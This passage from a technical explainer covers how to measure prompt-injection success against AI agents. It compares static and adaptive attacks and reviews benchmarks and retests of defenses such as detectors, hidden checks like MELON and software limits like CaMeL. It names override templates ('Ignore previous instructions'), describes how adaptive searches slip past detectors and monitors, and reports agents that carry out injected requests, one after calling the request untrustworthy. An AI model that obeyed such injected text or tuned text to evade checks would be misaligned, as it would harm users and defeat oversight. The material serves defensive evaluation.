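The tester needs to decide in advance how to handle crashed runs. Counting them as failed attacks makes an unreliable agent look secure, and leaving them out can bias the attack success rate if attacks cause some of the crashes. In the example, the tester repeated the crashed runs and reported how many there were.

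The most useful addition is a file with one row per run that gives the scenario, the wording, the run number and the outcome. Readers can use it to calculate clustered standard errors, compare a later system on the same scenarios and estimate S, W and R for their own tests. If the attack texts are too dangerous to publish, the tester can replace each one with a code, because readers don't need the text for any of these calculations.

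## Fixed attack sets and attackers that adapt

A margin of error applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and real attackers can use others. A static test averages over wordings chosen in advance, while an adaptive attack searches for a wording that works. In one recent comparison on the same agent and tasks, the original attack texts succeeded in 0.6% of tasks and the adapted ones in 95%.

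With the model version and configuration fixed, a static test with a set of wordings W estimates

average over s of [average over w in W of p(s, w)]

while the worst case for a single attempt is

average over s of [max over w of p(s, w)]

The maximum covers every possible text, so nobody can calculate it. A search for a strong attack ends with one wording for each scenario. The true success rate of those wordings can't exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound on the worst case. How close it comes depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts or the amount of computing power and labor the attacker may use. Many tests instead count a scenario as broken if any of k attempts succeeds, which gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve in k attempts.

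### How the search works

Most adaptive attacks propose a text, try it on the agent, score the result, revise the text and repeat. To attack Maria's calendar, a program would write a comment for the pottery studio's page and run a copy of her agent on the page. It would then check whether "Buy oranges" is in the calendar and use the result to revise the comment. The main types of adaptive attack differ in how they revise the text.

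| Type | How it revises the text | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates which changes would make the attacker's action more likely | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that succeed | Many attempts, at least some of them successful |
| Model-guided search | Has a language model study the failed run and write a new version | The agent's responses, or at least a verdict on each attempt |
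| Human | Relies on a person's judgment and experience | Skill, time and usually money |

Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so an attacker who uses gradients has to develop the text on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. The other three types only need to be able to run the agent. Testers often combine them, as Gray Swan does in its attacker Shade. Anthropic includes a live bug bounty among its tests against adaptive attackers.

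### From real web pages to adapted attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started from existing attacks. They collected pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and built a benchmark of 38,675 pages with injections, 32,187 of which came from real websites. They then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks from it.

The first attempt on each task used the original injection. After each failure, one language model diagnosed what went wrong and another wrote a new version. The new version could differ in wording, formatting and position on the page, but the attacker's goal, the user's request and the rest of the page stayed the same. The search reset the environment before every attempt and ended at the first success or after 64 attempts. The rates below are shares of tasks.

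| Agent | Original text, one attempt | Adapted, answer-only goals | Adapted, state-changing goals | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
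| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

An answer-only goal is to change what the agent tells the user, while a state-changing goal is to make the agent take an action, such as sending a message or editing a file. The gap in success rates between the two is widest for the most resistant agents. Attacks on Sonnet 5 achieved about 23 of the 291 state-changing goals, or about 8%, so a company that is mainly concerned about unauthorized actions would face a much lower risk than the overall success rate of 30.66% suggests.

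Results with the original texts barely predicted results with the adapted ones. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had identical rates with the original texts but were 17 points apart after adaptation. Sonnet 5 looked four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 before adaptation, but its rate afterward was less than half of GPT-5.5's.

However, the agents were mostly vulnerable on the same tasks. The search succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, which is 90% of the tasks where it succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent.

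The way Chen and colleagues selected pages may have lowered the starting rates. They kept a page only if at least four of six verdicts, two each from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified an injection. The set therefore probably underrepresents subtle attacks that these models miss. GPT-5.5, one of the three judges, had the lowest rate on the original texts. The effect may be modest, because a model that recognizes an attack doesn't always resist it. In a separate test of 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection when asked to look for attacks.

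### Adapting or just trying again

*BrowseSafe++* compares one attempt with the original text to up to 64 attempts with the adapted attack, so some of the increase could come from repetition alone. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts, gives an upper limit on how often repetition would succeed, since differences between tasks only make it less effective. For Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5, 64 repeats of the original text could have succeeded in at most about 31% of tasks, far below the 95% and 79% that the adapted attack achieved. For GPT-5.5, the limit is 27%, compared with 65%. For Sonnet 5, the limit is 73%, so its result alone can't rule out that repetition would have worked as well. But if the original text had a 6.5% chance per attempt in just under a third of the tasks and no chance in the rest, 64 repeats would have succeeded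 in only about 31% of tasks.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is a more direct test. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model performs a role, such as deciding which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker controls one part of the input, such as an author's reply to the reviewers. The models only return a structured answer and don't call tools, so the results may not fully apply to agents.

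Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Each pairing had five searches per scenario, for a total of 945, and each search allowed up to 15 attempts. The attacker could see its earlier texts, the target's replies and feedback from the program that checked for success, while the target started each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. For each target, the table shows the share of its 315 searches that had succeeded by each point in the search.

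| Attempts | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Both versions describe 945 searches, so the difference probably comes from how they score success. The total in this benchmark rises from 108 successes to 152 under a broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output.

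A good static test might do better than the first row, because it would use a fixed set of proven texts, while an attacker that expects 15 attempts may use the first one to explore. A control experiment on three scenarios is more informative. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see what had happened in earlier ones. Attackers with that history succeeded in 13 of 36 searches, and those without it succeeded in none. Two of the 13 are doubtful, because the target approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against zero is still a clear difference. At least in these scenarios, the attackers succeeded because they learned from their failures.

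### Why the best wording needs a second test

A search tends to choose wordings that were lucky as well as ones that are strong. Suppose an attacker tries 100 wordings, runs each five times and keeps the one with the most successes. If every wording truly succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that a particular one scores at least three out of five is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

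and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)^100 = 58%

On average, the winner would appear to succeed 52% of the time. Running it another 50 times would reveal the overestimate, because it would succeed only about five times.

Selection is still useful when some wordings really are better. If 5 of the 100 succeed half the time and the other 95 succeed 10% of the time, about three quarters of the wordings that succeed in at least three of five runs will come from the better 5. But the average true success rate of all the selected wordings is about 40%, even though each succeeded in at least 60% of its runs. Testers can use the original five runs to find promising wordings, but they need new runs to estimate how well those wordings work.

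An attack text may succeed only because it fits one user's request or one page's layout, and new runs on the same scenarios won't show whether it works elsewhere. To measure how well it generalizes, a tester has to run it on held-out scenarios, which were not used in the search, as CAISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the search produces a different text for each scenario, the tester can instead run the whole search on held-out scenarios.

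Errors by the judge cause a similar problem. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, a search with 64 failed attempts has a 47% chance of ending in a false success. The search may also move toward texts that fool the judge. In *BrowseSafe++*, a language model judged the answer-only goals, though it had to quote the part of the answer that supported its verdict. The test checked state changes directly, so the state-changing column is more trustworthy, and false successes could explain some of the gap between the two columns.

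Whether a test should count lucky successes depends on which attacker it is meant to represent. An attacker who can send 64 emails to the same agent needs only one to work, so lucky successes count. One who practices on a private copy and then sends a single email needs a text that works again. If the search finds a winning text for 65% of tasks and those texts work again half the time, the single email succeeds in about a third of tasks. Chen and colleagues ended each search at the first success and report no reruns of the winning texts, so their rates apply to the attacker who can send many emails.

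Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from 62 successful searches in order, three times against each of the three models. Against the model originally targeted, 67% of the replays succeeded, with rates from 44% for Opus 4.6 to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each replay could include several texts and stopped at the first success, so the text that succeeded in the original search may well work less often on its own.

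### When the search finds nothing

A search that fails in every scenario gives a lower bound of zero, which was already known. The failure may mean that the system is secure, or only that the search was bad.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) were unusually careful about interpreting a failed adaptive attack. They trained models to resist prompt injection and measured a large drop in attack success on static benchmarks. They also tried PISmith, an existing program that optimizes injections against a particular target. For most combinations of model and defense, its reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had no information about which texts were closer to working. Rather than report an adaptive attack success rate of zero, they wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks.

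This can easily happen when the reward is all or nothing. If one candidate text in 1,000 would succeed, a search that tries 500 has a 61% chance of finding no success, which would leave it nothing to learn from. Partial credit helps. The search in *BrowseSafe++* tracks how many of the conditions for the attacker's goal each attempt met, so it can build on attempts that met only some of them. Dhouib and colleagues considered such changes to PISmith's protocol outside the scope of their paper, so how well their models resist adaptive attacks remains unknown.

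A search can also fail because the attacker is unsuited to the target. In the scenario about accepting conference papers, GPT-5.4 attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 searches and failed every time. Against the same target, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 11 of 20 searches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded against itself in 15 of 20. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 would have missed a serious weakness. Jain and colleagues note that language models may refuse to write some attacks, which is one reason to include human attackers.

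How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on its power, the probability q that it would find a working attack if one existed. If the prior probability of a weakness is π, the probability after a failed search is

π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + 1 − π]

How much a failed search tells testers depends on q, the probability that the search would find a weakness if one existed. If the probability of a weakness was 50% before the search, a failure lowers it to 9% when q = 0.9 but only to 44% when q = 0.2. Testers can roughly estimate q by running the same search on a system with a known weakness, such as the same model without its defense. If the search fails there too, its failure on the defended model is almost no evidence that the defense works. If it succeeds easily there but makes no progress on the defended model, the evidence is stronger, though the defense may have blocked only that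 type of search.

Using several attackers also helps, though perhaps less than Jain and colleagues suggest. They report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone. But this took three times as many searches, and practically every success counted as distinct because the attackers wrote a new text for each attempt. The number of scenarios broken is a better measure. Using all three attackers instead of the best one raised that number from 9 to 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8 to 9 against GPT-5.4, but left it at 7 against Opus 4.6.

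### How much to give the attacker

Adaptive tests usually give the attacker advantages that a stranger on the internet would lack. In *BrowseSafe++*, the search had access to the agent's answer and the unmet parts of the goal, and it could restart from the same state after every failure. Someone who leaves a comment on the pottery studio's page has none of this information and doesn't know when Maria's agent will visit. Dhouib and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks give the adversary an extra capability and address a different question from static benchmarks. Anthropic also describes its many-attempt tests as deliberately permissive.

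Such assumptions can change the result a lot. In another control experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 57% of searches when the target forgot each attempt, and in 31% when the target could remember earlier ones. The rate was 15% when the attacker's instructions were also adjusted for a target with memory. A target may well start a fresh session for each email an attacker sends, but it stays in the same session when the attack takes place within one long conversation.

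Adaptive tests also require many model calls. In *BrowseSafe++*, a search against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took 9.7 attempts on average, and each revision required further calls to diagnose the failure and write a new text. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 searches, which used scenarios without tools, took about 26,000 model calls.

Results from attackers that adapt are hard to compare across systems because each system faces different texts, and the attacker may be better at attacking one system than another. With Opus 4.6 as the attacker, the success rate was 21.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.2% against GPT-5.4. With Gemini as the attacker, the rates were further apart, at 22.9% and 6.7%, and with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, both were 6.7%. The software around the attacking model also affects the success rate. In a competition where every team had to use the same open model, attack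 success rates differed by 23 percentage points between the best and worst attacking programs.

The main argument for adaptive tests is that a security claim has to hold against the best attacker, not the average one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that building a robust defense often looks easier than it is when the defense faces only static attacks or attacks with little computing power. For example, in CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. Attackers can also adapt without access to the victim's agent by practicing on a private account with the same product.

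This answer to the objection is convincing for a browser agent that millions of people use with the same settings, but weaker for a company's internal agent with a secret system prompt and unusual tools, because the attacker has to practice on a different system. Attacks transfer unevenly between systems. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on models other than the original target, 12% of the replays succeeded. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

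As critics point out, an adaptive success rate doesn't predict how often users will suffer an attack. Kimi K2's 95% rate doesn't mean that 95% of malicious pages will hijack it. The original texts in *BrowseSafe++*, which succeeded in at most 4% of tasks, are a better guide to how often users will be attacked. But a low rate on existing texts doesn't show that an agent is secure, because nobody has yet aimed those texts at that agent, so attackers have had little reason to improve them.

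### What fixed sets are still good for

Static tests make it practical to cover many applications, goals and types of attack. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 143,745 queries with 21 attack instructions, 185 injected tasks and a range of settings that included 37 real applications. They found that simple instructions worked better than complex ones, and that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually test. An adaptive search couldn't easily establish that simple instructions work better, because it would keep changing the instructions.

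Static sets also suit paired comparisons and regression tests because every system receives identical inputs. They can even include attacks written by people who adapted to their targets. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) bases its benchmark on 194,331 unique attacks collected from the public, which other researchers can rerun without recruiting new attackers. But the attacks may be less effective on a new model. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on public attack competitions, Jain describes hand-written attacks as labor-intensive to develop and brittle across models.

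A set collected from real websites can also be used to track what attackers are doing. Chen and colleagues dated each injection and found that attacks that assign the agent a new role grew from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. They also classified injections by type, position and goal. Of the 614 combinations they had seen by September 2026, 133 first appeared that year, so a set frozen at the end of 2025 would contain none of them. A classifier and a list of known phrases selected the pages, so the collection can't show how many attacks escape both.

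### Success against budget

Testers can avoid much of the argument over realistic attackers by reporting success rates under several attempt limits instead of one. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded in 4% of tasks with the original text, 79% within 8 attempts and 94% within 64. Readers can use the 4% figure if they expect only recycled attacks, or the 94% figure if they expect a patient attacker. The 79% figure is perhaps the most worrying, because it takes so few attempts to reach.

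How much a defense appears to help can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. A detector that screened pages before Flash-Lite read them lowered the success rate by 19 points at 8 attempts but by 9 points at 64. The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 after 10 attempts and slightly less vulnerable after 15, though neither difference is statistically significant.

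The end of the curve shows whether the search was still finding new successful attacks when it stopped. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the overall success rate rose from 9.0% to 11.4% between the 10th and 15th attempts, so the 15-attempt figure reflects where the researchers' compute budget ended. If a curve has been flat for many attempts, the search has probably found what it can, although a different kind of attacker might find more.

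These curves need their own error bars. The estimator for success within k attempts, which averages over every selection of k runs, doesn't work here because the attempts aren't interchangeable: the attacker writes the 15th text only because the first 14 failed. A tester has to treat each complete search as one observation, repeat it from the beginning several times per scenario, and cluster the results by scenario. The horizontal axis should also measure whatever limits the attacker. That is the number of emails sent if failed emails might alert the victim, or money or computing time if the attacker practices in private. In private, 64 attempts with an expensive model that analyzes every failure may cost more than 1,000 cheap attempts.

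## Whether reported defenses hold up when retested

Most published defenses against prompt injection looked strong when their designers first tested them, usually against fixed attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to these defenses, much of the protection disappeared. The defenses that have held up best use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do, but some also prevent it from completing many legitimate tasks.

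*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) retested 12 defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defense, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations chose the attack method they expected to work best and gave it a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

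More than 500 people also attacked defenses in an online competition. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, they collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Because the human result combines many people's efforts, a typical person might well do worse than the search.

The retesters followed each original paper's test procedure and warn that the figures may not be comparable across defenses. An attack success rate of 71% for one defense and 96% for another is therefore poor evidence that the first is safer.

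He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran a more uniform comparison of seven defenses on the small open model Qwen3-4B. They used five fixed attack templates and six automated methods that adapted to each defense. The table gives the highest success rate that any of these attacks reached, as a share of scenarios, next to the results of the 12-defense retest.

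| Defense | Type | 12-defense retest | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Added prompt | above 95% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Added prompt | above 95% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | above 90% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
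| DataSentinel | Hidden check | bypassed every time | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design | 6.0% | 30.0% |

The fixed attacks ran on 420 scenarios, but the adapted ones ran on only 40, which He and colleagues selected because a simple attack had already succeeded against the undefended model in those scenarios. Some of the increase from fixed to adapted attacks therefore comes from the choice of scenarios. Comparing each defense with the undefended model in the same column is safer.

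### Added prompts

The simplest defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting puts markers around tool output and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output to keep the model on task. In both cases, the model still reads the attacker's text and decides how to respond. If an attack presents the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, repeating the request does little to help the model recognize the attack.

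*The Attacker Moves Second* first ran AgentDojo's static attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching and measured success rates as low as 1%. Its adaptive search then succeeded against each defense in more than 95% of scenarios. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

Even the low success rate of static attacks depends on the test. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with five main models on the AutoDojo benchmark. There, AgentDojo's default attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 58.6% of scenarios with no defense and 51.7% with spotlighting.

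Some short prompts do help on some models. Ma and colleagues also tried placing one sentence before every tool output to remind the agent not to carry out instructions in the text that follows. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, this cut the success rate of the static attack from 22.6% to 4.9% and that of adapted attacks from 16.5% to 5.9%. The agent completed as many of its users' tasks as before.

Google had a similar result with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested it against an attacker trying to obtain the user's passport number through a calendar event. An automated attacker called TAP wrote texts that worked in up to 100% of test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0, but only 10.8% with the warning, even after TAP adapted to it. Because the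 warning is specifically about revealing private information, it might do much less to prevent an unauthorized payment. It could also interfere when a user wants the agent to share private information.

### Training against attacks

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. MetaSecAlign does this with examples of injected text. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded in 2% of scenarios, but the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second* raised that to 96%. A model trained to write attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, an earlier defense of the same type. Most of that model's attacks on these defenses imitated messages from the system.

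Rewording can defeat such training if the model has learned to recognize the style of its training examples rather than to distinguish the user's requests from everything else. Experiments by He and colleagues support this explanation. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B only against fixed templates, and an automated search still succeeded in 50% of the 40 selected scenarios. Training on attacks from a program rewarded for variety reduced the success rate to 17.5%.

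The full method, RETA, also trains the model to explain before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. Against RETA, the same search succeeded in 7.5% of scenarios, the highest rate of the six adaptive attacks. The average success rate over all six attacks was 2.9% for RETA, 12.5% for MetaSecAlign and 32.1% for the undefended model. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 3.8%, 5.0% and 14.2%, in the same order.

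These are good results for a first test, because He and colleagues included attackers that adapted to RETA. But 7.5% is only 3 of 40 scenarios (95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%), and nobody outside the team took part in these attacks. Under adapted attacks, the Qwen3-4B agent also completed fewer user tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%). Sometimes the model refused to use data that the task required. In some of the successful attacks, it wrote that the injected request was untrustworthy but then carried it out.

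MetaSecAlign did much better in He et al.'s study than in the 12-defense retest. Their strongest search succeeded in 25% of the selected scenarios with MetaSecAlign, compared with 57.5% with no defense. They limited that search to 200 runs of the agent per scenario, so a longer search might have succeeded in more of them.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate classifier that reads tool output before the agent does and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see.

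Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less help. The attacker received only the number of times each text had worked, and it had six rounds to improve the texts. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded in 28.0% of scenarios.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the money sent to a different account. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the default attack, which was plainly an instruction. The adapted version read like part of the bill and had no sentence that looked like an instruction, so PIGuard did not delete it and the agent paid the attacker.

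An attack text has to get past the detector and still influence the agent. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores as well as the reasons for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it began to write texts that got past the detector but no longer influenced the agent.

When He and colleagues tested PIGuard, it provided almost no protection against adapted attacks. The attacks succeeded in 33.8% of the selected scenarios with PIGuard and 32.1% without any defense, averaged over the six methods.

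Detectors can also delete text that the agent needs. In AutoDojo, Ma et al. had PIGuard score each sentence separately and removed the ones it flagged, and GPT-4o-mini's utility without attacks fell from 66.7% to 43.9%. He et al. found no such loss with PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, so the loss may depend heavily on how a developer installs the detector.

### Hidden checks

Some defenses run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text rather than the user's request.

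Both defenses infer an attack from a side effect, so an attacker can succeed with wording that avoids the side effect. DataSentinel's designers reported almost no missed attacks, but the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed it every time. Many of the successful texts were subtle. One redefined the agent's assigned task instead of telling the agent to abandon it.

Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defense, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the real run. When the researchers told the attacker how MELON works, it wrote texts designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the defense secret therefore gave only limited protection. MELON also makes the agent more expensive to run, using 40% to 58% more tokens on ordinary tasks with Qwen3-4B in tests by He and colleagues.

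### Limits enforced by software outside the model

All of the defenses above depend on a model to recognize or resist an attack. Another approach is to assume that an attack may change the model's output and to limit what can happen next. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, divides the work between two models. If Maria's agent used it, one model would receive only her request and write a short program that finds the studio's page, extracts the class time and creates one calendar event. The other model would read the page and extract the time, but it could not call any tools. Software would run the program, track where each value came from and check every tool call against written rules.

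The model that reads the page might fully follow the stranger's comment, but no step in the program creates an event called "Buy oranges". If the software rules out an action, the success probability p(s, w, v, c) is zero for every wording w, so searching for a better wording can't raise it. This holds only if the rules are correct and the attacker's text can't influence them.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and three related defenses. Progent uses a language model to derive a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. DRIFT uses a language model to plan the agent's steps and judge any departure from the plan. ROPE, which several of the same researchers designed, blocks a tool call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted text. In the table, utility is the share of 57 user tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, and the other figures are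 the shares of 389 scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: utility | Static | Adapted | GPT-5.4-mini: utility | Static | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
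| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The adapted attacks sometimes did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required every adapted text to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is more relevant. Shi and colleagues at Google got a similar result. In 8 of 24 combinations of defense and attack method, texts developed without the defense worked better than texts adapted to it. They suspect those defenses confused the search without making the model more robust.

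Adapted attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 0% to 1.8% of scenarios across the five models. DRIFT was more sensitive to wording, probably because a language model helps enforce its limits. On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, adapted attacks on DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often as static ones, though still in less than 10% of scenarios.

Neither of the other retests tested this approach. None of the 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* were of this type, and He et al. left such defenses out because they thought current benchmarks couldn't compare them fairly with trained models.

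### What software limits leave uncovered

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that the information it acts on is true. The comment on the pottery studio's page could give a false time for the class, and Maria's agent would then create the event at the wrong time. A rule against using times from web pages would prevent this, but the agent could no longer do what Maria asked. Software that controls only tool calls also can't stop an attack whose goal is to change what the agent tells its user.

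The problem is worst when users delegate the decision about what to do, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list that someone else can edit. The software then has no independent description of what the user wants. In such cases, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data, which blocks the attack but also much of the task.

CaMeL lowered utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, and on four of the five models it lowered utility more than the other nine defenses did. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier result on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more open-ended tasks, in which agents using CaMeL completed none of their users' tasks and none of the attacker's. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility by less than 4 points on AgentDojo's tasks, but on AgentDyn it reduced the same model's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. Utility on AgentDyn was higher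 with ROPE, at 43.3%.

Whether such a loss of utility is justified depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, CaMeL reduced utility from 89.5% to 38.6% and the success rate of the static attack from 22.6% to 0.8% of scenarios. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains such an attack. Over 100,000 tasks, CaMeL would prevent about 22 hijackings and leave about 51,000 more tasks unfinished, or roughly 2,300 for each hijacking prevented. That might be acceptable for an agent that can transfer large sums, but it would be hard to justify for one that sorts newsletters.

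### Output filtering and its 15,000 attacks

Software can also check what a model writes before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them through ordinary chat. Defenses that relied on instructions to the model all failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. The longest-lasting one put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. It leaked no secrets in a first test of 25 rounds but failed in round 277 of a longer test. An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

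The filter is meant only to keep known text from appearing word for word in a reply. In this test, the user was the attacker, and an attack succeeded if it caused a leak in the conversation. The result doesn't apply to an agent that a web page has tricked into sending an email or moving money.

The scoring method also makes a result of zero almost inevitable, because the scoring program looks for secrets and phrases copied from the system prompt, and the filter blocks much the same text. If an encoded or reworded secret got past the filter, the scoring program would count the attack as a failure, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Even with 15,000 attacks, the upper limit on the success rate therefore applies only to word-for-word leaks.

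The number of attacks is also unclear. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the total for each of the two configurations that included the filter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

### Whether defenses survive a paraphrase

The results of an adaptive search don't measure how well a defense would cope with someone who rewords an attack without seeing what happens. The five fixed templates that He and colleagues used come closer to measuring this, because they ran every template on the same 420 scenarios without revising any template. These are the attack success rates on Qwen3-4B, as shares of scenarios.

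| Template | No defense | Spotlighting | PromptGuard | PIGuard | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore previous instructions | 25.2% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| InjecAgent (from another benchmark) | 25.7% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Important message | 27.4% | 29.0% | 20.0% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Tool knowledge | 41.9% | 35.5% | 31.2% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Imitated chat format | 46.2% | 45.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

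PromptGuard stopped three of the templates almost completely and did little against the other two. Someone who tested it with only one template could conclude it was nearly perfect or nearly useless. PIGuard and MetaSecAlign did well against all five, but the adaptive search still reached success rates of 50% and 25% against them on the selected scenarios. So a defense can withstand several wordings its designers didn't choose and still fail against an attacker who searches for a better one.

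These templates differ in format and apparent speaker as well as phrasing, so they are not strictly paraphrases. Shi and colleagues did test paraphrasing, but as a defense. They had another model rewrite the retrieved text before Gemini 2.0 read it, hoping that the attacks depended on their exact wording. This helped only marginally. An automated search had already optimized those attacks to work across many conversations, which may have made them less dependent on particular words. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve the malicious request.

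None of these retests directly measured whether a defense survives paraphrasing. A tester could measure this by running a fixed set of paraphrases with the defense on and off. Comparing the change in attack success rate across paraphrases would show how much the protection depends on wording.

### Whether defenses survive a model update

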